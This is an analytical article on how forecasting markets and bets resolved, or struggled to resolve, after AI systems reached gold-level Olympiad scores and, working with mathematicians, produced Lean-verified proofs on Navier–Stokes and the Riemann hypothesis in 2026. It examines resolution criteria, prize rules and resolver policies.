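People had first translated the problems into formal language by hand. Some solutions took minutes, but the whole effort took two to three days of computation, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. If the systems had scored one more point, a question asking only for a gold-level score would have resolved YES, but one with the Grand Challenge's time limits would have resolved NO.

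The translation caused some confusion. A commenter on the forum post *AI achieves silver medal standard* objected that AlphaProof had received the answers to three of the solved problems and only had to prove them, whereas contestants must also find them. This would have been a serious objection, because finding the answer is often a good part of the work, but the commenter later marked it as probably retracted.

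AlphaProof's best result was on problem 6, which almost no student solved. Under Christiano's rule, however, the hardest problem that year was problem 3, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. AlphaProof failed on problem 3. The rule worked rather well here, though it could easily have looked like a technicality. Epoch AI examined AlphaProof's proof of problem 6 and found a long, tedious analysis of cases, quite unlike any of the seven solutions in the graders' guide. The two problems AlphaProof failed to solve were both combinatorics and could not be solved that way.

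### Two scores of 35 in ordinary language

On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five of that year's six problems. OpenAI's Alexander Wei says the model worked under the same rules as the students, in a statement reproduced in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. It had two sessions of four and a half hours, read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools or the internet. Three former Olympiad medallists graded each proof independently and had to agree on the score. The model scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold.

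Two days later, Google DeepMind reported the same score on the same five problems in Luong and Lockhart (2025), *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Its model, a version of Gemini with a mode called Deep Think, explores several lines of reasoning at once before answering. Google had also given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints about Olympiad questions. This time the Olympiad's own graders marked the proofs, and its president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) described the two results as the first AI scores above the gold threshold.

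The Olympiad's organisers seem to have expected formal proofs too. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said they had emailed the company about two months earlier to propose a version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and by Brown's account nobody offered it an alternative.

Two other companies did use Lean. Harmonic announced formal proofs of the same five problems in *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* and published them for anyone to check. ByteDance Seed (2025), the research team of TikTok's owner, solved four problems and part of a fifth with its system Seed Prover after three days of attempts. The Olympiad certified its score as 30 points, which was worth a silver medal but would have been worth gold in 2024 or 2026.

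None of the four results met the Grand Challenge's conditions. OpenAI and Google had not used Lean, and Harmonic had published its proofs but not an AI that others could rerun. On the Lean community forum, one participant wrote that nobody seemed to be claiming otherwise. Another thought the organisers might relax the open-source requirement, since it was meant to make results verifiable and there were other ways to do that.

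Mathematicians had other reservations about the comparison with students. Terence Tao, a former gold medallist, asked readers to imagine a team whose leader gives the students several days per problem, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, lets them work together and submits only the best attempt. Students who would struggle to win bronze might then reliably win gold. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, Emily Riehl made a similar point about models that write many solutions and choose one. She also quoted Dolinar's warning that the Olympiad could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people had been involved.

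These objections mostly concern how to compare an AI's score with a student's, and they do not affect the proofs, which anyone could read. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* answers that nearly all high-school students would score zero even with most of the forms of help Tao describes, which is probably true. But the accounts of how the models worked rest largely on the companies' word, and if a forecasting question limits time or bans tools, its resolution can only be as reliable as those accounts.

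### Epoch AI's case that the result showed little

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) bases its objection on the difficulty of the problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates Olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is very easy by Olympiad standards and 50 is "brutal". An ordinary Olympiad has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, the five problems that the models solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50.

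AI systems had already solved problems rated above 25. AlphaProof solved problem 6 in 2024, which was rated 40, and in May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. Solving the five easier problems therefore didn't demonstrate a new ability, and failing on the sixth ruled out only an extraordinary leap. Forecasters would have learned much more from a problem rated 35 or 40, but the exam had none.

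In one of the forecasts it published before the contest, Epoch AI gave a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a strikingly creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, normally the hardest problems of each day. Both models solved problem 3, but it was unusually easy that year. More than 15% of the students solved it, the highest share for a problem 3 in over ten years, and the proof comes from trying the obvious substitutions. The models therefore met the criterion without showing the creativity that Epoch AI was looking for.

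The argument is convincing about the hardest mathematics that AI could do at the time, but less so about reliability, as Epoch AI partly concedes. The two models had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap, in a format that no computer could check for them. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, found that the publicly available models it tested all scored below 40% on the same problems, even though its procedure had each model generate 32 attempts and pick the best. The July results were therefore important new evidence about whether language models could write dependable proofs, but much weaker evidence about whether AI could be mathematically inventive.

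Christiano had written that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, but that he would update less if the AI won without solving the hardest problems. In 2025 no AI solved problem 6, the hardest under his rule. He had given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem and 8% to one winning gold, which did happen, apart from possible quibbles about conditions.

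### Five questions about one event

Forecasters had been trading on the gold medal for years by then, in several markets with different rules. Austin Chen, a Manifold co-founder, had based Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* on the Christiano–Yudkowsky disagreement. It became one of the site's larger markets, with about 2,900 traders, and stood at 45% not long before the result. The user jack wrote Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, with much more detailed conditions. Another user, Lovre, asked a narrower question in Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025).

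Metaculus had a question on when an AI would first win the gold medal. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* gives the question's criteria and describes a private bet that used them without the requirement for open-source code. Polymarket's contract for 2025 attracted about $1 million in trading, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trades.

| Question | Rule that decided it | Outcome |
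|---|---|---|
| Austin Chen (Manifold) | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges that an AI built before the Olympiad got gold | Apparently YES |
| jack (Manifold) | Gold-level score on the 2025 problems within the students' time limits, reported within a month; formal or ordinary language | Google's result met the conditions for YES |
| Lovre (Manifold) | People outside the developer could run the AI before the problems came out | NO, July 29, 2025 |
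| Metaculus | Gold-level score on the most recent Olympiad, by an open-source AI | The July 2025 results did not qualify, because both models were closed |
| Polymarket, 2025 | The Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize site shows that an AI has won its challenge or prize | Apparently NO; YES traded at 0.1 cents |

Austin Chen's question rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, although one forum commenter thought the result did not yet meet the standards of the bet. A trader who had bet on a gold medal later reported a profit from the market, so it evidently resolved YES. Some traders had been nervous about leaving the decision to two named people, because either could say YES and neither had promised to apply the wording strictly. The previous December, Manifold had annulled a parallel version that used its cash-prize currency, apparently because the criteria were too loose for a market with cash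 prizes.

Lovre's question resolved NO because the public could not use either model, though nobody disputed the gold-level scores. Lovre meant the question to test whether people could give the new problems to a model that already existed and get gold-level solutions, and the *MathArena* results showed that they couldn't.

Polymarket's result is harder to defend. The rules open with the question of whether "any AI gets a gold medal", and a reader might reasonably think Google's officially graded score came close enough. Strictly speaking, though, no AI could ever get one, since only people under 20 may enter. The two resolution sources named in the rules are the sites of separate competitions, with requirements that the headline doesn't mention. One of these competitions had never adopted official rules. A trader would have had to follow the links to learn that a closed model writing in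 English was unlikely to count, however well it did.

While jack's question stood at about 70%, one commenter pointed out that real-money markets were nearer 30%, and another guessed that those markets required open-source AI. The difference in criteria probably explained most of the gap. Anyone who averaged the prices to estimate the chance of a gold-level AI would have got a number that was not a valid estimate for either criterion.

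### Deadlines after the problems are public

Solutions to Olympiad problems appear online within about a day of the exam, along with discussions and close variants, and these can end up in a model's training data. But Austin Chen's question ran to the end of December, five months after the exam.

One trader repeatedly decided not to bet for this reason. He argued that by December any leading model would have been trained on the problems. A company might then announce a gold-level score and say that it had filtered the Olympiad out of the training data, and how the market resolved would then depend on whether Christiano or Yudkowsky believed the company. Others pointed out that the AI had to exist before the contest. He replied that companies build a language model in many stages over many months, so it is hard to say when one was "made", and its developer has an interest in naming an early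 date.

The late deadline allowed for delayed announcements. A company might finish a system in June, test it in July and keep the result secret until autumn, and a question that closed in August would miss it. jack's question allowed one month for a report, which he said was enough time to finalise and publish results while keeping the risk of accidental training on the solutions low. Metaculus counted only the latest Olympiad, which excluded old problems but still left almost a year in which a new model could be trained on the current ones.

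Early in 2025, a trader proposed testing OpenAI's o3-mini on the 2024 problems and settling Austin Chen's market if it did well enough. Christiano replied in the comments that he would now judge only by the 2025 Olympiad, using an AI built before the contest.

Solutions can also reach a model through the people who use it. Soon after the exam, two researchers reported that they had got gold-level proofs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model, using a system of prompts and repeated checks. A trader asked whether this should change the resolution of Lovre's question. Lovre said no, because the researchers had given the model hints and sampled many solutions. He added, half joking, that any model would get a perfect score if someone pasted in the solutions and asked for a copy. Someone who knows the solution can also steer a model towards it without meaning to. Lovre offered a fair test using the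 2026 problems. If the same prompts also took the same models to gold or nearly gold, he would admit his mistake and pay YES bettors twice what they would have won.

### Perfect scores in 2026

Students at the next Olympiad, in Shanghai, sat their exams on July 15 and 16, 2026. A week later two Chinese companies announced that their models had scored 42 out of 42. Huawei used a system called Celia, and Xiaohongshu, a social media company known in English as RedNote, used dots-note-3.0, the lightest of a new family of models. Only seven of the 666 students matched that score, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026).

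The procedure addressed some of the previous year's complaints. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the organisers graded its proofs and that the rules forbade human help. Publicly available systems were also catching up. Deedy Das, an investor, reported that he had given the problems to four leading models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, and that all four scored 42. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), by the coding-tool company Cline, describes a gold-level run that cost about 12 cents. The perfect scores include full marks on the hardest problem, one year after the window for Christiano's 4% forecast had closed.

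Polymarket had opened a contract for 2026 the previous November. It kept the wording of the 2025 rules, changing only the dates, and used the same two websites as sources. YES nonetheless traded at 78 cents in April, when Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, a page that tracks the market, warned of "open resolution ambiguity", and at 82 cents in June, according to Struct. After the perfect scores, Polymarket's listing for *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* gave YES a chance of between 15% and 22%.

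The price of a contract on an AI winning gold fell by about three quarters at around the time two AIs solved every problem. Most likely, the June buyers had relied on the headline, or had expected the two sources to recognise a success of this kind, and the July results made people look at the rules. Only about $10,000 was traded in total, so a handful of people could have moved the price, and the drop is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

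Releasing dots-note-3.0 as an open model would not be enough for the YES side. Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that RedNote promised to release it as open source "in the near future". But the Grand Challenge requires release before the Olympiad begins and proofs in Lean, and the AIMO Prize has its own approved competitions. The contract runs until December 31, 2026, and under its rules even a perfect score marked by the Olympiad's own graders does not settle it.

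## Machine-found proofs and the Millennium Prize Problems

Lean mattered far more in research mathematics than it had a year earlier at the Olympiad, where some people had expected it to decide the gold medal. Between September and November 2026, AI systems and mathematicians working with them settled two of the six open Millennium Prize Problems, and computers have checked the proofs. Forecasters therefore have little reason to doubt the proofs. Most of the forecasting questions depend instead on whether a journal has published the proof, how much of the mathematics came from a person, or similar conditions.

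### Navier–Stokes with and without an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. For each small parcel of the fluid, they amount to

acceleration = push from pressure differences + friction within the fluid + outside force

where the outside force might be gravity or a stirring spoon. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere after a finite time, which they call breakdown or blowup. *Navier--Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), a set of notes from a lecture by Javier Gómez-Serrano, presents the prize problem in this two-sided form. A proof of either answer would settle it.

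The official description accepts either a proof that flows with no outside force always stay smooth or a proof that some smooth flow breaks down under some smooth outside force. Both statements could be true. Water might always stay smooth without an outside force, yet reach infinite speed under a carefully designed smooth one. Someone who found such a force would solve the official problem without learning what happens to water in its absence.

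OpenAI's result of September 8, 2026 was a breakdown of this kind, with a force acting on the fluid. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. About 10,000 AI agents, running on a model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, worked largely on their own for 88 hours. The computing power probably cost millions of dollars. OpenAI checked the proof in Lean.

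On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, produced with heavy reliance on AI, that breakdown can happen without an outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations, which leave out friction. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check. Terence Tao discussed the results that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.

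Suppose a question had asked whether anyone would solve the Navier–Stokes problem by October 1, 2026. It should resolve YES, because the September proof establishes one of the statements in the official description. But a forecaster interested in fluids with no external force acting on them would have had to wait until November. The September result is better evidence of what AI can do alone, since two mathematicians were closely involved in the November result.

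### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Alpöge made a second announcement on November 20. Working with Anthropic's Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859.

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at certain points, and if the hypothesis is true, all of these except some well-understood "trivial" ones lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. The positions of the zeros control how regularly the primes occur. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, for example, and the standard formula overestimates the number by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error in counting the primes up to a given number never grows much faster than the square root of that number.

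Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. Volunteers counted 175,187 files and about 17 million lines without a single comment, according to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. No person could check that by reading it, but a day later the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

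1. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the archive without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Without this check, a file could in principle redefine "Riemann hypothesis" as something easy and prove that.
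4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The checkers cannot provide an explanation of the proof. When Maier wrote, nobody could explain the whole argument, including Alpöge, who had said that he had not mastered large parts of it. He had also written that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that number a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the true length as 60,000 pages.

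Within twelve days of the announcement, the proof had been greatly shortened and partly explained. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that it passed six checkers the next day. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has also drafted a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory, which reduces the hypothesis to 13 further statements but does not prove any of them outright. On December 2, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that still lacks one essential arithmetic bound.

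### A median of 2035

Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that, days before Alpöge's announcement, Metaculus forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unresolved until 2035. He notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month earlier. The Metaculus estimate had been in the 2040s as recently as July, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

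The hypothesis was an unusually clear target, and Mathlib already contained its statement, so the question's wording does not explain this miss. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users do not keep their forecasts current, so an up-to-date median would have been somewhat earlier than 2035, but he doubts that it would have been anywhere near 2026. Forecasters also had a strong hint on October 6, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a known open problem. One concerned a weaker version of the hypothesis, called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but six weeks later the median was still nine years away.

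Traders may then have overcorrected. Another Millennium problem, P versus NP, asks whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz quotes Patrick McKenzie, a writer on finance and software, who saw the probability of a resolution before 2028 rise from 5% to more than 50% on a real-money market. Mowshowitz thought the jump was too large, but also that 5% had been too low.

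### Clay's conditions for a prize

Several questions leave the judging of proofs to the Clay Mathematics Institute. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) requires a solution to answer the official description of the problem and appear in a refereed journal of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution. The institute may appoint a committee to examine the work only after these conditions are met, and it can still decide to give no prize.

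A formal proof posted in an archive on a personal website has not been published in a refereed journal. The Clay Mathematics Institute can relax its requirements for an outlet if experts advise that a solution is probably correct, so such a proof might conceivably qualify. The two-year waiting period would still apply.

The Clay Mathematics Institute takes no submissions for the prize and will not respond to demands for recognition, so OpenAI's statement that it will not claim the money has little practical effect. The rules refer to awards to "one person" or to several solvers, but they don't cover the case where the solver is a computer program. They direct the institute to consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights. This could matter for Navier–Stokes, because Buckmaster attributes much of his success to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.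 The deliberations stay confidential for at least 50 years and the institute owes solvers no explanation, so someone who loses money on its decision may never learn the reason.

The Clay Mathematics Institute commented on the Riemann proof on December 4. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and predicts an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". The institute acknowledges that the rules date from a time when formal verification was much less developed, but maintains that their principles, which concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", remain valid.

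"Understanding" is new as a condition. The 2018 rules refer to general acceptance, and when they were written it could be assumed that mathematicians would accept a proof because specialists had read and followed it. But many mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof within days because Lean had checked it, though they could not follow it themselves. Going by the wording of the rules alone, someone could argue that the proof already has general acceptance, but the December statement makes that reading hard to defend. The institute has sole discretion over its rules, so in practice its reading prevails.

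### The fine print applied

According to Solflare's listing, Kalshi's contracts on the next Millennium Prize pay only if the Clay Mathematics Institute officially announces an award. In June 2026, their prices implied a 13% chance of an award before 2028, 33% before 2029 and 38% before 2030.

The two-year wait makes the earlier prices look odd. An award before 2028 required a journal to publish a solution by the end of 2025, which had already passed, and an award before 2029 required publication within about six months. Traders had presumably not checked the institute's own rules, or expected the institute to change them. If a journal published one of the autumn's proofs in January 2027, the institute could not give a prize under its present rules until January 2029, too late for these contracts.

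Kalshi's requirement of a positive proof, "not a counterexample or disproof", is clear for the Riemann hypothesis. For Navier–Stokes, a trader holding NO could argue that a proof of breakdown disproves smoothness, which is part of the problem's usual name, "existence and smoothness". The case for YES is stronger, because the official description includes breakdown among the statements to prove, and Clay's rules treat an answer in either direction as a full solution. Kalshi's terms also promise a YES for an award on "any" unsolved problem, which supports the same reading. Still, the contract would have been less open to dispute without the phrase "not a counterexample or disproof".

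Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI to solve a problem independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the result. Its small group of forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and about a 25% chance of it happening before 2030. In early December 2026, OpenAI's paper was three months old, which is very little time for peer review, and there was no paper on the Riemann proof to review.

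Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* is stricter about autonomy. People may design, train and prompt the model, but they may add "no new mathematical insights". The fine print accepts either a peer-reviewed paper or "an officially accepted CMI submission" as evidence, but the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) accepts no submissions, so only the paper is a real option. The deadline is also ambiguous. The last clause requires a "qualifying proof" to become public before 2030, and a trader could read this as covering a proof posted in 2029 and refereed in 2031.

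A related question, Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, handles that problem better. It resolves to the year the qualifying paper first became public, as a preprint or in a journal. If referees approved OpenAI's paper in 2028 and the resolver accepted that the AI had worked autonomously, the answer would still be 2026. The rule would suit the Riemann proof less well, because the code came out in 2026 and a paper may not appear until later. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reported in September that mathematicians were starting to use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing it up in a form that others could follow. A rule based on the first paper will date such results too late.

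The looser questions leave more to the resolver's judgment. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, which the user isinlor posted on Metaculus in 2020, stood at 38% in November 2025, with 230 forecasters. The answer depends as much on how the resolver reads "next" as on how they read "AI". If "next" goes by date of discovery, the problem was Navier–Stokes, and the agents' 88 hours make a good case for YES. If it goes by date of award, the problem could be the Riemann hypothesis, where the case is weaker. The question is scheduled to resolve at the end of 2034, five years after forecasting closes, which leaves time for journals and the institute to act.

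On Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, a commenter asked where the line was between an algorithm working alone and a mathematician who used a computer for one step. The reply gave examples. The four-colour theorem, which mathematicians proved in 1976 by having a computer check a long list of cases, would not count. AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that learned to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, would count, and so would a correct reply to a simple prompt. Another commenter objected that examples do not show how to judge a new kind of case, and Alpöge's collaboration with Claude is such a case. The title gives the end of 2028 as the deadline, but the market closes a year earlier.

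| Question | Navier–Stokes, September | Riemann hypothesis, November |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, next prize | No award yet; "disproof" clause could cause a dispute | No award yet; a positive proof |
| Metaculus, "operating independently" | Perhaps independent; needs a journal | Not independent; needs a paper and a journal |
| Manifold, before 2030 | Autonomy open to dispute; needs a journal | Fails on human insight |
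| Metaculus, "solved by AI" | Good case for YES | Weaker case, and possibly not the "next" problem |
| Manifold, end of 2028 | Probably counts | Between the examples |

The institute had awarded no prize by December 4, so Kalshi's condition for YES remains unmet. Questions that require journal publication cannot resolve YES until that happens. The only clear resolution came much earlier, when Manifold resolved NO on whether an AI would get credit for one of the problems by the end of June 2025. OpenAI's result came 14 months after that deadline.

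Questions that never mention AI can be simpler to resolve. The resolver of Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which had already closed to forecasts by January 2025, at 58%, does not need to decide whether people or AI did the thinking. Manifold's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by an amateur?* divides possible solvers into amateurs and everyone else, which now looks dated. It accepts a published proof with a general consensus behind it, so it could resolve well before any prize is awarded. The resolver would then have to decide whether 10,000 AI agents count as an amateur. NO seems right, since the question resolves NO for any solver who isn't an amateur, though its author was surely thinking of people.

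### How much of the work was Claude's

Two days after the announcement, Gary Marcus disputed the idea, common on social media, that AI alone had proved the Riemann hypothesis. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he argues that the proof needed extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician and that current AI could not have found it alone. He adds that the work relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that at least hundreds of people had built over years. He doubts that the success will carry over to other fields because they have nothing comparable.

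Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, gives Claude a much more impressive role. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas in a simplified setting. He writes that he "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting" and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

Alpöge's main example concerns Sergei Stepanov's method for proving a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method relies on a polynomial that is zero many times over at each point being counted. A polynomial's degree limits how many zeros it can have, counting repeats, so it also limits the number of points. Being "zero many times over" has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. The idea was to imitate each repetition with a theta lift, an operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another, and to chain many of these lifts together. Claude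 suggested that for a sum over primes up to X, the chain should have about √X links, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this detail to astonish other mathematicians.

The two accounts differ more in tone than in fact. Alpöge chose the problem, brought the starting ideas and steered Claude to the right setting. Claude then supplied steps that he could not have supplied. By Alpöge's own description, a person contributed mathematical insight, so the proof fails Manifold's clause against human mathematical insight. A resolver can reach that ruling without deciding who deserves more credit.

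Marcus is right on the narrower point about social media, but his claim that AI could not have done it alone is harder to support. A person's contribution to a proof does not show that the proof was impossible without them, and nobody seems to have tested the same model on the hypothesis without Alpöge. Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the work had introduced no new techniques, which will turn out to be wrong if the chain of theta lifts is as novel as Alpöge thinks.

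Other mathematicians have had trouble describing what Alpöge did. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) first said that he had literally "discovered" the proof, like someone who finds a book in an enormous library. After a reader complained, the blogger agreed that this made Alpöge sound too passive and admitted to not knowing how to judge the achievement. The blogger also disagreed with Brian Conrad, a mathematician who had called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. The blogger thinks this complaint belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it.

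OpenAI's September proof is the stronger candidate for autonomy, but the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper, which names only OpenAI as author, acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. Under Manifold's rules, the proof's autonomy would depend on whether the mathematicians supplied ideas or only tidied the text.

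Another question is whether the agents drew on other people's work. OpenAI started work on September 1 after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. The rumours turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had made progress on Navier–Stokes and had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster says he does not know whether OpenAI used their data, and he accuses nobody. OpenAI maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It first wrote that de-identified data derived from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped its models, but that it could not rule this out. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI told the *New York Times* a day later that Buckmaster's prompts over the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system.

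A rumour that a problem is solvable can help a company decide where to spend millions of dollars on computing power, but it is not a mathematical insight. Manifold's fine print lets people curate only "publicly available" training data, so the result would fail that clause if private drafts in the training data had influenced the model. The resolver cannot check whether they did and would have to decide whether to believe OpenAI.

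### Litt's bet on an *Annals* paper

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, tried to put a similar target into a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. The bet was roughly on whether AI would be able to do a research mathematician's best work. They chose as their criterion papers of the standard of the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals.

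Litt bet Besiroglu that AI models would not, by 2030, autonomously produce number theory papers at the level of those the *Annals* published in 2025, with Litt as the judge. He gave three-to-one odds, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. He would pay Besiroglu $750 if it happened and collect $250 if it didn't. Litt would break even on average if the chance were 25%, so he was acting as if he thought it was lower. He thought it quite likely, though, that AI would be involved in such a paper.

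The bet's terms avoid some of the trouble with the Millennium questions. The paper only has to be good enough for the journal, so nobody has to wait for the referees. One of the bettors decides whether it is good enough, which works only if the other trusts him.

In Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt placed the open problems that AI had helped solve by then at about the level of a middling or easy Olympiad problem. He thought at the time that AI might settle some "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year, meaning ones that somebody had stated in print and cared about.

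On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten open problems. Litt conceded within days, more than three years before the deadline, although he said the criterion had still not been met and he expected it to be met very soon. His concession settled the bet without a ruling on any particular paper. That was probably fortunate, because the Riemann proof, the year's most famous number theory result, would have done little to settle it. The proof came three months later, a mathematician had guided it, and there was no paper to compare with those in the *Annals*.

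Litt said that he had been wrong about the speed of progress and about what meeting the criterion would mean. He had imagined that models able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them, but this was "definitely not true" of the models he saw in August. Their best work covered "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. For a long time the models did not do very good research, although a person who knew as much mathematics almost certainly would have, so Litt had concluded that they lacked some necessary abilities. Some of those abilities came sooner than he expected, and others turned out to be unnecessary because, on suitable problems, the models could compensate with skills in which they far surpassed any person.

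## How judges settle the unforeseen case

Litt had only one opponent, so he could end his bet by conceding. When a question has hundreds of forecasters, nobody can concede for a whole side, so a resolver has to rule. The ruling is hardest when an AI system has done something the question's author never considered.

### The choices open to a resolver

A resolver can apply the fine print literally, even if the answer looks odd, or follow its evident purpose, which is what the question writer was trying to find out. While the question is still open, the resolver can clarify the rules by explaining a doubtful phrase, or amend them by changing what counts. The resolver can also annul the question, or let a panel or a vote decide.

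Forecasters who expect different rulings should give different probabilities, even if they agree about AI. Suppose a question asks whether an AI will reach the gold-medal standard at next year's Mathematical Olympiad, and the fine print counts only formal proofs because its author did not think of any other kind. In this invented example, there is a 30% chance that an AI reaches the standard with formal proofs and a 20% chance that one reaches it only in ordinary language. A forecaster who expects the judge to follow the fine print should answer 30%, while one who expects the judge to accept either kind of proof should answer 50%.

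| Expected response to a success in ordinary language | Best forecast beforehand | Who gains if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the letter and resolve NO | 30% | People who read the fine print |
| Apply the purpose and resolve YES | 50% | People who went by the headline |
| Annul | 37.5% | Anyone who was heading for a bad score |
| Pay each side half | 40 cents | Holders of the cheaper side |
| Ask a panel or hold a vote | Between 30% and 50% | People who predicted the judges correctly |

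The 37.5% is 0.30 divided by 0.80, because an annulled question earns no score and a forecaster can ignore the cases that lead to annulment. The 40 cents is the average value of a contract that pays a dollar 30% of the time and half a dollar 20% of the time. Readers cannot infer what forecasters believe about AI from one of these numbers unless they know which ruling the forecasters expected.

If the resolver clarifies in March that ordinary language will count, the forecast should jump from 30% to 50% that day. The clarification helps everyone who reads or forecasts afterwards. But a trader who read the fine print correctly and sold YES at 30 cents is now 20 cents worse off on each contract, and will probably trust the next set of rules less.

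A concession hurts only the person who makes it and changes nobody else's score. People also tend to trust it because it goes against the speaker's interest. It is the easiest way to settle a bet, but it requires a loser willing to admit defeat.

### The platforms' current policies

Metaculus administrators follow a question's written text "whenever possible", and say they do so for fairness. If two people study the criteria carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, one of them will get a poor score without having made a mistake. Their combined forecast is also less informative, because they were answering different questions. When the outcome does not fit the text, Metaculus would rather cancel the question than guess.

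*Types of specification problems in forecasting* notes that cancelling a question reduces the incentive to take part, because forecasters' work may go unrewarded. Cancelling can also distort track records. If a platform cancelled a question whenever AI did something unexpected, it would score its forecasters mainly when AI did roughly what people expected, and they would probably look more accurate than they are.

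In its competitions, Metaculus decides every resolution "at its sole discretion" and may change one later if it finds an error. It generally does not change the prizes when this happens, so a forecaster whose answer is later ruled correct may still not be paid. Under its *Question Writing* guidance, Metaculus rejects most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which is enough time to check a source but hardly enough to investigate what an author meant five years earlier.

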